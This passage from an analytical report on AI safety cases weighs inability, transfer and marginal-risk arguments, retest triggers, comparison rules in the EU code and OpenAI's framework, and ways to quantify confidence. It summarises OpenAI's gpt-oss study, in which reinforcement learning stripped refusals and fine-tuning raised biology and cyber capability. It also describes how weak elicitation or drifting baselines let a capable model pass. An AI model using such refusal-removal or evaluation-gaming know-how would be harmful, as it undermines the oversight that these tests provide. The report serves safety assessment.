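Suppose the rule is to retest every six months, and D is 12 months. Tools could then improve the model by a factor of about 1.41 between tests, so the allowance for later tools can fall from 2x to 1.41x. The allowance must also cover the time needed to run the tests and act on the results. METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

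Balesni and colleagues propose testing at regular intervals of general capability instead, for instance whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) has grown by a set amount. The margin then has to be larger than the biggest jump in dangerous capability that could occur within one interval. This rule works for new models in a family, but an unchanged model would never trigger it, even if the tools around it improved greatly. A developer who relies on this rule alone needs enough margin to cover a model's whole period of use.

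A third option is to retest when a specified event occurs, as in the revision procedure that Goemans and colleagues require for novel attacks. In the cyber example, the trigger could be a public agent that scores 1.5 times as high as the testers' scaffolding on similar models. The margin then has to cover that 1.5x gain, any further progress before the retest is finished, and any better agents that their owners keep private.

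If a company's policy commits it only to running new tests "periodically" or "as appropriate", readers can't check whether the margin is large enough, because the policy doesn't limit how much could change before the next tests.

New evidence should also trigger a review, even if neither the model nor its tools have changed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an investigation in which METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5x or more. METR's interval ran from about 1.3x to 3x, so the two estimates are compatible and don't show that the rate rose in those six weeks. But Cotra read the new report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

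Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors continuously check whether a safety case still holds and revoke the developer's certification if new evidence invalidates it. This gives the developer less say over when to retest, which matters because the developer has a commercial reason to decide that no retest is due.

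## Arguing from a model that is already released

Running a full set of capability tests on every new model is slow and expensive. A developer can avoid much of this work by comparing the new model with one that people already use. Two quite different arguments start from that comparison.

In the cyber example, non-experts solve 28% of the exercises with a released model, and apprentices solve 35%. If non-experts also solve 28% with the new model, the developer can argue that the released model is below the threshold and the new one is no more capable, so the new one is below it too. This report calls this the transfer argument, because it transfers an earlier determination to a new model.

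Suppose that non-experts solve 50% with either model. The transfer argument fails, because the released model is over the threshold. The developer can still make the marginal-risk argument that anyone who wants this kind of help can already get it, so the new model adds little. That may be a good reason to release the new model, but it doesn't show inability, since both models make a non-expert better than an apprentice.

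Let c(N) and c(R) be the capabilities of the new model and the reference model, and let τ be the threshold. The transfer argument is:

If c(R) < τ and c(N) ≤ c(R), then c(N) < τ.

For the marginal-risk argument, let H(S) be the chance of serious harm when the set of models S is available. The claim is that adding N raises this chance by no more than a small amount d:

H(S with N) − H(S) ≤ d.

The threshold τ does not appear in the second formula, which can be true however high H(S) already is.

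### What each argument assumes

| Premise | Transfer argument | Marginal-risk argument |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier assessment | A sound determination put the reference model below the threshold, and it still holds | Not needed |
| Skills | The new model is no better at any skill that matters | The new model adds little at any such skill, alone or combined with existing models |
| Elicitation | Testers tried at least as hard with the new model | Testers tried at least as hard with the new model |
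| Access and safeguards | Attackers can do no more to the new model than the earlier determination allowed for | Attackers can already get the reference model, with no stronger safeguards than the new one will have |
| Measurement | The tests rule out a lead big enough to cross the threshold | The tests rule out a lead big enough to matter |
| What remains | The threshold is in the right place | A small addition to the existing risk is acceptable |

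In a transfer argument, any mistake about the reference model carries over to the new one. If the original testers missed 10 points of ability, the released model's true score is 38%, and a new model that matches it is also over the apprentices' mark. The earlier finding may also be out of date. Testers should therefore run both models with the latest tools. If the old model now scores 36%, an equal score from the new one is evidence against inability in both models.

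Testers also have to compare the models skill by skill. Suppose the released model finds the flaw in 60% of systems and can exploit 5% of the flaws it finds, while the new model finds the flaw in 35% and can exploit 30% of those it finds. Both models average 32.5% across the two skills, but the new model can complete an attack on 10.5% of systems, compared with 3% for the released one.

A tie can also mean that the test is too small. If each model attempts 100 exercises, a score of 40%, well over the apprentices' 35%, is not significantly better than a score of 28%. If both models score 50% on 100 exercises, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −14 to 14 points. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 770 exercises per model. These figures treat the two sets of results as independent, and using the same exercises for both models usually narrows the interval.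 Tests that are too easy or too hard can also produce ties. For example, two models that solve every exercise may still differ greatly at real attacks.

### The case for marginal risk

A developer who withholds a model cannot withdraw the models that others have already published. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that an open model, one with widely available weights, should be judged by the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. They point out that researchers who leave out this comparison can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. For example, an open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet.

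Kapoor and colleagues' framework requires an analyst to identify the threat and the likely attackers, describe the existing risk and defences, show what open models add, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They concluded that those six were not enough by themselves to show that open models increase the risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

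The framework can also count against a release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated vulnerability detection, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because fine-tuned open models had made it much easier for non-experts to produce images of specific people. The cyber judgement dates from February 2024 and depends on defenders continuing to have better access to the best tools, so applying it to later models requires new evidence.

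Because this framework counts society's defences, a low marginal risk might mean only that companies repair their software quickly, in which case it would not be evidence that the model is unable to find flaws. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks or cover unforeseen risks.

Marginal risk can also understate the combined effect of several releases when each developer relies on it. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success with today's tools and a 5% chance with either of two new models, and having both models is no better than having one. If the two developers release on the same day, each can truthfully say that its model adds no risk beyond the other's, even though the two releases together raised the chance of success by four percentage points.

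Equal scores don't guarantee that the new model adds little, either. If two models each solve 40% of the exercises but have only half of their successes in common, an attacker with both can solve 60%, which is 20 points more than with the released model alone. For a marginal-risk argument, testers should count the exercises that the new model solves and no available model does.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

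In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as a capable attacker could, and reported the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). OpenAI then used a transfer argument and a marginal-risk argument in deciding to release the model.

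The researchers imagined an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, data on the dangerous subject and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to almost zero. They then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. The biology version learned to use a web browser better and trained on biology questions, including spotting errors in laboratory protocols, where early experiments had found the largest gap between the model and experts. The cybersecurity version trained on 264 capture-the-flag exercises.

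For the transfer argument, Wallace and colleagues compared these versions with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both subjects. For the marginal-risk argument, they compared the biology version with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run some of the biology tests.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with open models |
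|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
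| Professional-level capture-the-flag exercises | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on five simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

The 3-point figure for the capture-the-flag exercises comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). According to the card, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in either subject.

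The transfer argument is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. Wallace and colleagues describe o3 as well below High for cybersecurity, and no version of gpt-oss beat it on any of the cyber tests. The unequal elicitation also made OpenAI's conclusion harder to reach, because the researchers gave gpt-oss special training and compared it with an ordinary o3.

The 0% scores on the simulated networks are direct evidence that both models lacked something needed to attack a network, though they can't show which model is better. The strength of that evidence depends on why the models failed. Many of gpt-oss's failures in the cyber tests came from poor time management, mistakes with tools and giving up too early, which better scaffolding might fix. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways of raising the capture-the-flag scores, and none added more than four percentage points. But they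 used fairly simple scaffolding and acknowledge that more elaborate kinds have helped in other studies.

They also estimated that it would take 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level set. That many attempts might deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but a well-resourced attacker could make them while searching a copy of open-source software for flaws. The model's low scores are therefore weaker evidence of inability for the second kind of attack.

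In SecureBio's biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, so the transfer argument depends on how far o3 was below the High threshold. OpenAI was already treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Every model also scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for PhD-level experts, on the test of unwritten laboratory knowledge.

Comparisons with people give better evidence of inability. Every model scored below the median expert (42%) on questions about errors in published protocols, and below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) on troubleshooting unpublished ones. If a novice cannot succeed without help with troubleshooting, these scores support a bottleneck argument that does not rely on the earlier judgement about o3. The author would still have to show that the novice needs help at the level of those experts.

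The study also casts doubt on filtering dangerous material from training data as evidence of inability. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous content and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no sign that gpt-oss was worse at biology than o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut back in this way. A developer who relies on filtering therefore needs to show that it lowered the relevant scores.

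OpenAI had METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang review the fine-tuning method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. One of the more important recommendations for an inability argument was to use stronger scaffolding across all the evaluations. OpenAI did not adopt it, expecting little gain.

### Similar to other open models, but how dangerous?

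Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk but did not significantly advance what open models could do, because another open model scored at or near its level on most of the tests. They had not given the other open models the same malicious fine-tuning as gpt-oss, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

However, counting tests is a poor way to measure how much a new model adds. Gpt-oss was significantly better than the other open models at troubleshooting unpublished protocols, even before the malicious fine-tuning. If troubleshooting is the step that stops novices, better help with it could enable them to cause harm, even if the models tie on the other tests.

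Convenience can matter too. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor, and the smaller one runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory. For an amateur, a rival with the same scores that needed much more hardware would be a worse substitute. Wallace and colleagues compared only test scores, but they acknowledge that models might also differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune.

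A more basic objection is that a model can be similar to other open models and still be dangerous, because all of them may be. The tests are fairly good evidence that gpt-oss was not much better than its rivals, but this is compatible with all of them giving novices dangerous help. Overall risk also matters more than relative risk for avoiding a race to the bottom, because each developer can defend its release by pointing to the others. Wallace and colleagues partly accept this. They warn that a series of open releases could gradually bring models to High or Critical without any single release making a clear jump, and they want developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

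At the start of its study, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Before the study ended, other developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI found both competitive with the fine-tuned model. Those releases strengthened the marginal-risk argument, although gpt-oss itself had not changed.

### How small steps add up

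Suppose a developer allows each new model to score up to 5% higher than its predecessor, on the grounds that such a small difference is harmless. After ten releases, the permitted increase is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63, or 63%. A fixed anchor prevents this, because the developer compares every release with the same fully assessed model:

| Release | Highest permitted score, compared with the predecessor | Highest permitted score, compared with a fixed anchor |
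|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28% | 28% |
| 1st | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| 4th | 34.0% | 29.4% |
| 5th | 35.7% | 29.4% |
| 10th | 45.6% | 29.4% |

The fifth release can exceed the apprentices' 35% even if every release follows the predecessor rule. In practice, the steps could be larger than 5%. The first step in the table is only 1.4 percentage points. If the test is small, a developer who accepts any difference that is not statistically significant could accept a much larger step.

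With a fixed anchor, the developer eventually builds a model that exceeds the limit and has to assess it in full. If the assessment shows that this model is also below the threshold, it can become the new anchor. This does not restart the drift, because the developer has compared the new anchor with the threshold itself, not with another model.

With marginal risk, the drift can happen across several companies. Suppose each developer may raise non-experts' scores by at most 5 percentage points over what they can do with the best available tools. Unaided non-experts solve 10% of the exercises, so the limit starts at 15%. If a careless developer then releases a model that helps them solve 40%, the limit for everyone else rises to 45%, well above the apprentices' score. The careful developers' models can then pass without being any safer, because the baseline includes released models.

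A developer can avoid choosing between a moving baseline and a fixed one by reporting both how far the model is from the threshold, measured against a fixed anchor, and how much capability it adds beyond the models people can already get. If only the second result is favourable, the developer may still have a case for release, but should stop describing the model as unable to cause the harm.

### Rules that permit these comparisons

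The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. The code's safety rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, let a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model.

To serve as the reference, a model must either have been on the market before the rules were published or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the model and must have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet these conditions:

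- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in its capabilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

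Requiring the new model to pass on every benchmark is a good safeguard against misleading averages, but other parts of the rule are weaker. The benchmarks can be "light-weight", so they may miss abilities that fuller elicitation would reveal. An older model can qualify as the reference without going through the full assessment. The reference model's risk may also be acceptable only because of its safeguards. A new model that matches it would then be no more dangerous in use but might still be highly capable. A developer could therefore satisfy the rule without an inability argument.

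The rule seems to limit drift. A model that skipped part of the assessment because it was similar to a reference model has not completed the full process, so on a natural reading it can't become the reference for the next model. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped part of the assessment. During that time, the newer model could remain in use without a valid comparison.

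A successful comparison also reduces outside scrutiny. The developer no longer needs independent evaluators to test the model for the risk in question, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer may be excused from publishing a summary of its safety work. Outsiders are then less likely to notice a bad comparison.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a looser version of the transfer argument. If OpenAI fine-tunes, compresses or distils (trains a new model on the outputs of) a model it has judged to be below High, the result ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. This is sensible for a single step, but small increases could add up over a chain of models if each one relies on the judgment made about the one before it. Under the framework, publishing an existing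 model's weights can also require a new assessment, which helps with the premise about access.

A separate clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in an area where another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

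| Rule | Kind of argument | What a successful comparison allows | Protection against drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, "similarly safe or safer" models | Transfer, though of acceptable risk and not necessarily of inability | Less assessment and outside testing | Apparently, as the reference must normally be fully assessed |
| OpenAI, models derived from one below High | Transfer | No extra safety measures, ordinarily | Only a check for significant increases |
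| OpenAI, other developers' releases | Marginal risk | Weaker safeguards | OpenAI must stay more protective than the other developer |

The clause requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the least careful developer, but it doesn't stop OpenAI from weakening its safeguards each time that developer does. Each change might add little to the overall risk, and the clause sets no fixed date from which to measure the total increase.

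Even so, the clause is clearer about what it permits than an inability claim with a moving baseline. OpenAI can use it only for a type of harm where another company's system has already reached High or Critical, and must say publicly that it is relaxing its safeguards. A developer that adds the rival's model to the baseline could release the same system with the same relaxed safeguards and announce that the system had stayed below the threshold.

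## Working out how much confidence the whole argument deserves

An author who has defended every premise of an inability argument will usually be fairly confident of each one but certain of none. In the cyber example, an author might be 95% sure that the list of routes is complete, 95% sure that the exercises represent real attacks, 95% sure that the testers got as much out of the model as a non-expert could, and just as sure of nine other premises. The argument needs all twelve to be true, so the chance that it is sound can't be higher than 95% and may be much lower.

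### The product rule and the sum of doubts

Call the premises A₁ to Aₙ, and let P(Aᵢ) be the author's confidence in premise i, expressed as a probability. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that all of them hold is

P(all) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × …

where P(A₂ | A₁) is the chance that the second premise holds if the first one does. When the premises are independent, learning that some of them hold doesn't change the odds for the others, and the formula becomes a plain product:

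P(all) = P(A₁) × P(A₂) × … × P(Aₙ).

An author who has no idea how the premises are related can still calculate a minimum. Let dᵢ = 1 − P(Aᵢ) be the doubt about premise i. The argument is unsound if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that can't exceed the separate chances added together. Therefore

P(all) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ),

or zero if the doubts add up to more than 1. This holds however the premises depend on one another. There is a maximum too, because the premises can't all hold more often than the least certain one does.

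Adding up the doubts about each premise gives the exact chance that at least one fails when no two premises can fail together. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* wrongly gives independence as the condition. If two independent premises each have a 10% chance of failing, there is a 1% chance that both fail. Adding the doubts counts that 1% twice and gives 20%, but the chance that at least one fails is 19%.

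That difference is trivial for two premises but grows with the length of the argument. In this table, the author is 95% sure of every premise:

| Number of premises | Minimum (sum of doubts) | If independent (product) | Maximum | Confidence each premise needs for 95% overall, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 86% | 95% | 98.3% |
| 7 | 65% | 70% | 95% | 99.3% |
| 12 | 40% | 54% | 95% | 99.6% |
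| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% | 99.7% |

If each of the twelve premises is 95% likely to be true, the chance that the argument is sound could be anywhere from 40% to 95%. It is 95% if the premises are either all true or all false.

### Both rules applied to the monitoring branch

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on an example claim from the monitoring branch of the cyber template, that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. For illustration, they assumed a confidence of 0.6 that monitoring detects every such attack within a day, 0.9 that the developer then revises its safety case within five days, and 0.8 that it takes the model offline within one more day.

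Those three figures alone would give 43% by the product rule and at least 30% by the sum of doubts. But each step from evidence to claim also has a side-claim, such as that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. A further side-claim joins the three steps. With the side-claims included, the product rule gives 20% and the sum of doubts gives 0%.

The inputs are invented, but Barrett and colleagues also did a calculation that doesn't depend on them, working backwards from a target confidence. The branch has seven components, counting the side-claims. To be 95% confident in the branch, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component under either rule. If the developer were only 95% confident in one component, they would have to be certain of the other six. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be extremely difficult to reach for any of these claims, and the branch is only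 a small part of a safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reworked this example in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. They created Assurance 2.0, the method for writing and assessing safety cases that Barrett and colleagues had applied. They point out that multiplying the three confidences gives an exact result here even though the claims are not independent. Each claim is worded to assume that the previous step succeeded, so the three confidences are the terms of the chain rule. Other authors can do the same by estimating their confidence in each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. In the cyber example, they would ask whether the testers did enough elicitation, assuming that the exercises do represent real attacks.

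Both rules give the chance that every premise is true, but a conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. If monitoring took two days to detect an attack and the company revised its safety case in three, the model could still be offline within the week. Barrett and colleagues set the confidence in a claim equal to the chance that all its premises hold, but that chance is only the minimum confidence the claim deserves. So a 54% chance that an inability argument is sound doesn't imply a 46% chance that the model is dangerous.

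### Premises that fail for the same reason

Premises in a real safety case are rarely independent. Barrett and colleagues note that monitoring, revision and shutdown may depend on the same budget, team and research, in which case a company that is slow at one will probably be slow at all three.

Test results often share a weakness as well. Suppose a developer runs six test suites with the same scaffolding, and the argument needs all six scores to be close to what an attacker could achieve. The scaffolding has a 4% chance of being poor, which would make every score too low, and each suite has a 1% chance of a fault of its own. Confidence in each score is then about 95%, and confidence in all six is 0.96 × 0.99⁶, or about 90%. The product rule would give only 74%, because it counts the same doubt about scaffolding six times.

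A shared weakness can therefore justify a figure above the product, but only if the author can identify the weakness and estimate how likely it is. Otherwise, saying "the premises are related" is just an excuse for choosing a number near the maximum. Identifying the weakness also helps the developer decide what to work on. Removing all doubt about the scaffolding would raise the total from 90% to 94%, while fixing one suite's own faults would raise it only to 91%.

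### Separate lines of evidence for the same claim

Adding a necessary premise lowers confidence, but adding a second line of evidence for the same claim can raise it, because the claim keeps some support if one line fails. Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied such arguments in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, where each "leg" is a separate argument for one claim. One might expect two legs to give more confidence than either alone, just as engineers sometimes build two different versions of a program so that the system works as long as either version does. Littlewood and Wright used a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of variables and their dependencies with probabilities attached, to model the dependence between the legs.

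If the legs are independent, the doubts about each can be multiplied. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and static analysis (inspecting the code without running it) gives 90%. The doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are independent, to get 89.5%.

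That last step lowers the figure too much. Even if the methods aren't independent, testing alone would still justify 95%, so adding the second method shouldn't push the figure below that. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

Dependence lowers confidence here, whereas it helped with the six test suites. Suppose a set of automated exercises and a trial with non-experts each leave 10% doubt about the inability claim. If the two are independent, the combined doubt is 1%. If 6 of those 10 percentage points come from the possibility that both used the same poor tools, the combined doubt is about 6%.

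Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence adds. With C for the claim and E₁ and E₂ for the two pieces of evidence,

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The second piece of evidence adds most if it would be surprising given only the first, but unsurprising if the claim is true. Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident that a model lacks an ability after it fails one test suite, and that a model without the ability always fails. If the same testers run another suite with the same tools, a capable model that failed the first might fail again 95% of the time, so a second failure would raise the reviewer's confidence only to 81%. If an outside team with better tools ran the second suite, that capable model might fail only 30% of the time, and a failure would raise the reviewer's confidence to 93%. A developer with the budget for one more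 round of testing should generally use different testers.

### From a flawed argument to the risk of harm

Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how likely serious harm is. The chance that the argument is sound doesn't answer that question by itself, but Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that connects the two. Let X be the harm and A the statement that the argument is sound:

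P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A risk assessment supplies only P(X | A), the risk on the assumption that its own reasoning is right. For an illustration, take an inability argument that puts the risk of a serious attack at one in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument contains a flaw, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it does. The total is

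0.8 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.2 × 1/1,000 ≈ 2 in 10,000.

This is about 200 times the argument's one-in-a-million estimate, and more than 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Reducing that estimate to one in a billion would barely change the total, while halving the chance of a flaw would halve it.

Ord and colleagues point out that the same applies to a report that concludes a catastrophe is impossible. Such a report establishes only that P(X | A) is zero, and P(X) can still be well above zero. This problem especially affects inability arguments because "the model cannot do it" is a claim of impossibility.

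Ord and colleagues collected some indirect evidence on how often careful arguments are flawed. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many papers with serious errors are never retracted. Studies of hospital drug charts implied that staff made a dosing error in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives were at stake. Roughly 11% of the statistical results in a random sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes, mostly from rounding and transcription. These rates don't transfer directly to safety cases, but they make it hard to believe that a safety case has only a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error.

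An argument can be flawed in its background theory, its model of the particular problem, or its calculations. For an inability argument, the theory that fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities might be wrong, the list of threat models might omit the route that attackers choose, or someone might fit a curve incorrectly, as METR did with its time horizons.

Ord and colleagues argue that if a report puts a risk at one in a million, a flaw in the report could mean the true risk is much higher but only very slightly lower. For a reported risk near the middle of the scale, a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. They also argue that the exercise isn't hopeless just because every argument could contain an error. Adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is flawed, and the remaining chance may be small enough to accept given the stakes.

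The twelve premises give a rough estimate of the chance of a flaw. If the risk given a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is about 0.5 in 10,000 if the premises are either all true or all false, 4.6 in 10,000 if they are independent, and 6 in 10,000 at the minimum confidence of 40%. The assumption about dependence can therefore change the total by a factor of up to about twelve.

The risk given a flaw may be uncertain by far more than that. It depends on the kind of flaw, how many people would attempt an attack, and how well the developer's safeguards work. An inability argument leaves out the safeguards by design. If the safeguards would stop nine attacks in ten, the 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 10,000, and the total in the reviewer's example falls from 2 in 10,000 to about 2 in 100,000. That reduction comes from the safeguards, so it does not strengthen the inability argument.

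### Whether the numbers deserve trust

All these calculations start from somebody's estimates. Barrett and colleagues suggest getting these from language models, using a version of the Delphi method, in which an organiser combines the judgements of a panel of experts. They argue that a panel of models is easier to reproduce than a panel of people and potentially more transparent. An outsider could then check how the developer arrived at 95%, but the models might give the same wrong estimate every time.

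In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve methods and found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered one example with a plausible answer. When Graydon and Holloway changed the inputs of such examples, several of the methods gave implausible answers.

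Bloomfield and Rushby describe one of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, in which a system is claimed to be safe because its designers eliminated every hazard on a list. With 85% confidence that the list was complete, the method gave 89.5% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence in the list to 0.01%, the result fell only to 86.4%. This would be a serious problem in an inability argument. If a reviewer used the method on the cyber example, having almost no confidence in the list of threat models would barely lower the confidence in the conclusion.

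Bloomfield and Rushby reply that an assessor using Assurance 2.0 would never reach that calculation, because they would first check the logic and the defeaters, and would reject a premise that almost nobody believes. If the assessor carried on regardless, Bloomfield and Rushby's rule multiplies by the confidence in the list, so the result would be 0.009%. This answers the counterexample, but Graydon and Holloway asked for controlled experiments or historical studies, and Bloomfield and Rushby defend their method mainly with worked examples.

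Practitioners are mostly sceptical of quantitative methods too. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. Thirteen viewed these methods negatively and one positively. Some thought that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", since managers and regulators may trust it more than they should. Others doubted that experts could turn what they know into a single figure, or expected a regulator to ask how anyone had proved it. Some methods also require several inputs for every part of the argument, so an industrial case with about 500 parts would need well over a thousand numbers.

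The interviews are better evidence about attitudes than about how well the methods work. Diemert and colleagues recruited people through their own professional networks, and only two of the 19 had used a quantitative method on a real system. All 19 relied on some form of review, and twelve had used defeaters. One interviewee's organisation began searching for defeaters after it had produced safety cases for several releases of a product, and it found about 25 problems that it had missed in the earlier cases. The same interviewee was the only one who viewed quantitative methods favourably, having found that experts could usefully react to a rough initial estimate.

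Words can mislead as well. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. Their example against numbers is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on low risk estimates even though engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

### Choosing the wrong rule

By 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby had stopped recommending the product rule and the sum of doubts for general use. They found that both give very low figures for the top claim of almost any large argument and largely ignore how the argument works. Their newer method chooses a rule according to how the sub-claims support the claim above them. Applied to three sub-claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, the rules give very different results:

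| Rule | Result | Situation it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 55% | All three must hold, and nobody knows how they are related |
| Product | 61% | All three must hold, and they are independent |
| Average | 85% | Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem |
| Highest value | 90% | The three overlap completely, so the strongest includes the rest |
| Product of doubts | 99.7% | They are independent lines of evidence for one claim |

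An author who wanted a high figure could get one by changing how the estimates are combined, without changing the estimates themselves. In an inability argument, averaging needs the most care, because Bloomfield and Rushby intend it for arguments divided by hazard, and a list of threat models looks like such a division. If an author is 90% sure that each of three threat models is closed, the average is 90%. That is a fair estimate of the chance that the one attack somebody eventually tries will fall under a closed threat model. But the inability claim is true only if all three are closed, and the chance of that is about 73% if the three are independent.

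### The penalty for being thorough

Under both the product rule and the sum of doubts, each additional uncertain premise lowers the overall confidence. Barrett and colleagues object that a more thorough safety case will therefore tend to get a lower score. Under the product rule, an author who lists five premises at 95% each gets 77%, while a more careful colleague who lists twelve from the same evidence gets 54%. Rewarding high scores would encourage authors to leave out side-claims.

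Bloomfield and Rushby suggested that assessors could raise the figure by hand when an argument takes smaller, better-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues consider such adjustments ad hoc and subjective, and want authors to at least justify them.

One problem is that people tend to give a premise 95% confidence however much it assumes. A five-premise version of a twelve-premise argument still relies on the other seven assumptions, which are hidden inside its broader premises. If an author splits a premise held with 90% confidence into two independent halves, each half should get about 95%, and confidence in the whole argument should stay the same. An assessor can therefore compare two scores fairly only after checking that both cases cover the same assumptions.

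### Comparing arguments and deciding on a release

Bloomfield and Rushby, who created these rules, did not mean them to settle a decision alone. They argued in 2022 that no single measurement can capture confidence in a safety case. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby have also said that the absolute figures mean little, and that assessors should use them only to compare versions of an argument or to see where more work would help most.

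In the monitoring branch, for example, the confidences including each step's side-claims were 48% for detection, 81% for revision and 56% for removal, which multiply to 22%. Making revision certain would raise the product only to 27%. Improving detection from 48% to 68% would raise it to 31%, so the developer should probably start there, even if the estimates are rough. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to begin with the defeaters that are most likely to prove justified, would do the most damage to the top claim, and take the least effort to investigate.

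A release decision is harder because the developer has to decide whether the argument is good enough, not just whether it is better than another version. In Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported, whatever the numbers are. Bloomfield and Rushby allow minor doubts to remain only if their combined risk is tolerable, so ten unresolved warnings of the same kind might be acceptable but a hundred might not be.

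If the decision depends on a particular probability, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend making that probability part of the claim, so that the safety case must include a direct argument for it. The claim in the cyber example already does this by limiting uplift to one percentage point. A large enough trial could test that limit, but no experiment could directly test a statement that the author is 95% confident in the argument.

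## Reconstructing a published determination step by step

Most published determinations leave out their premises, and nobody can say how confident they are in an unstated premise. A reader who wants to know whether the results support the conclusion has to write out the missing argument first.

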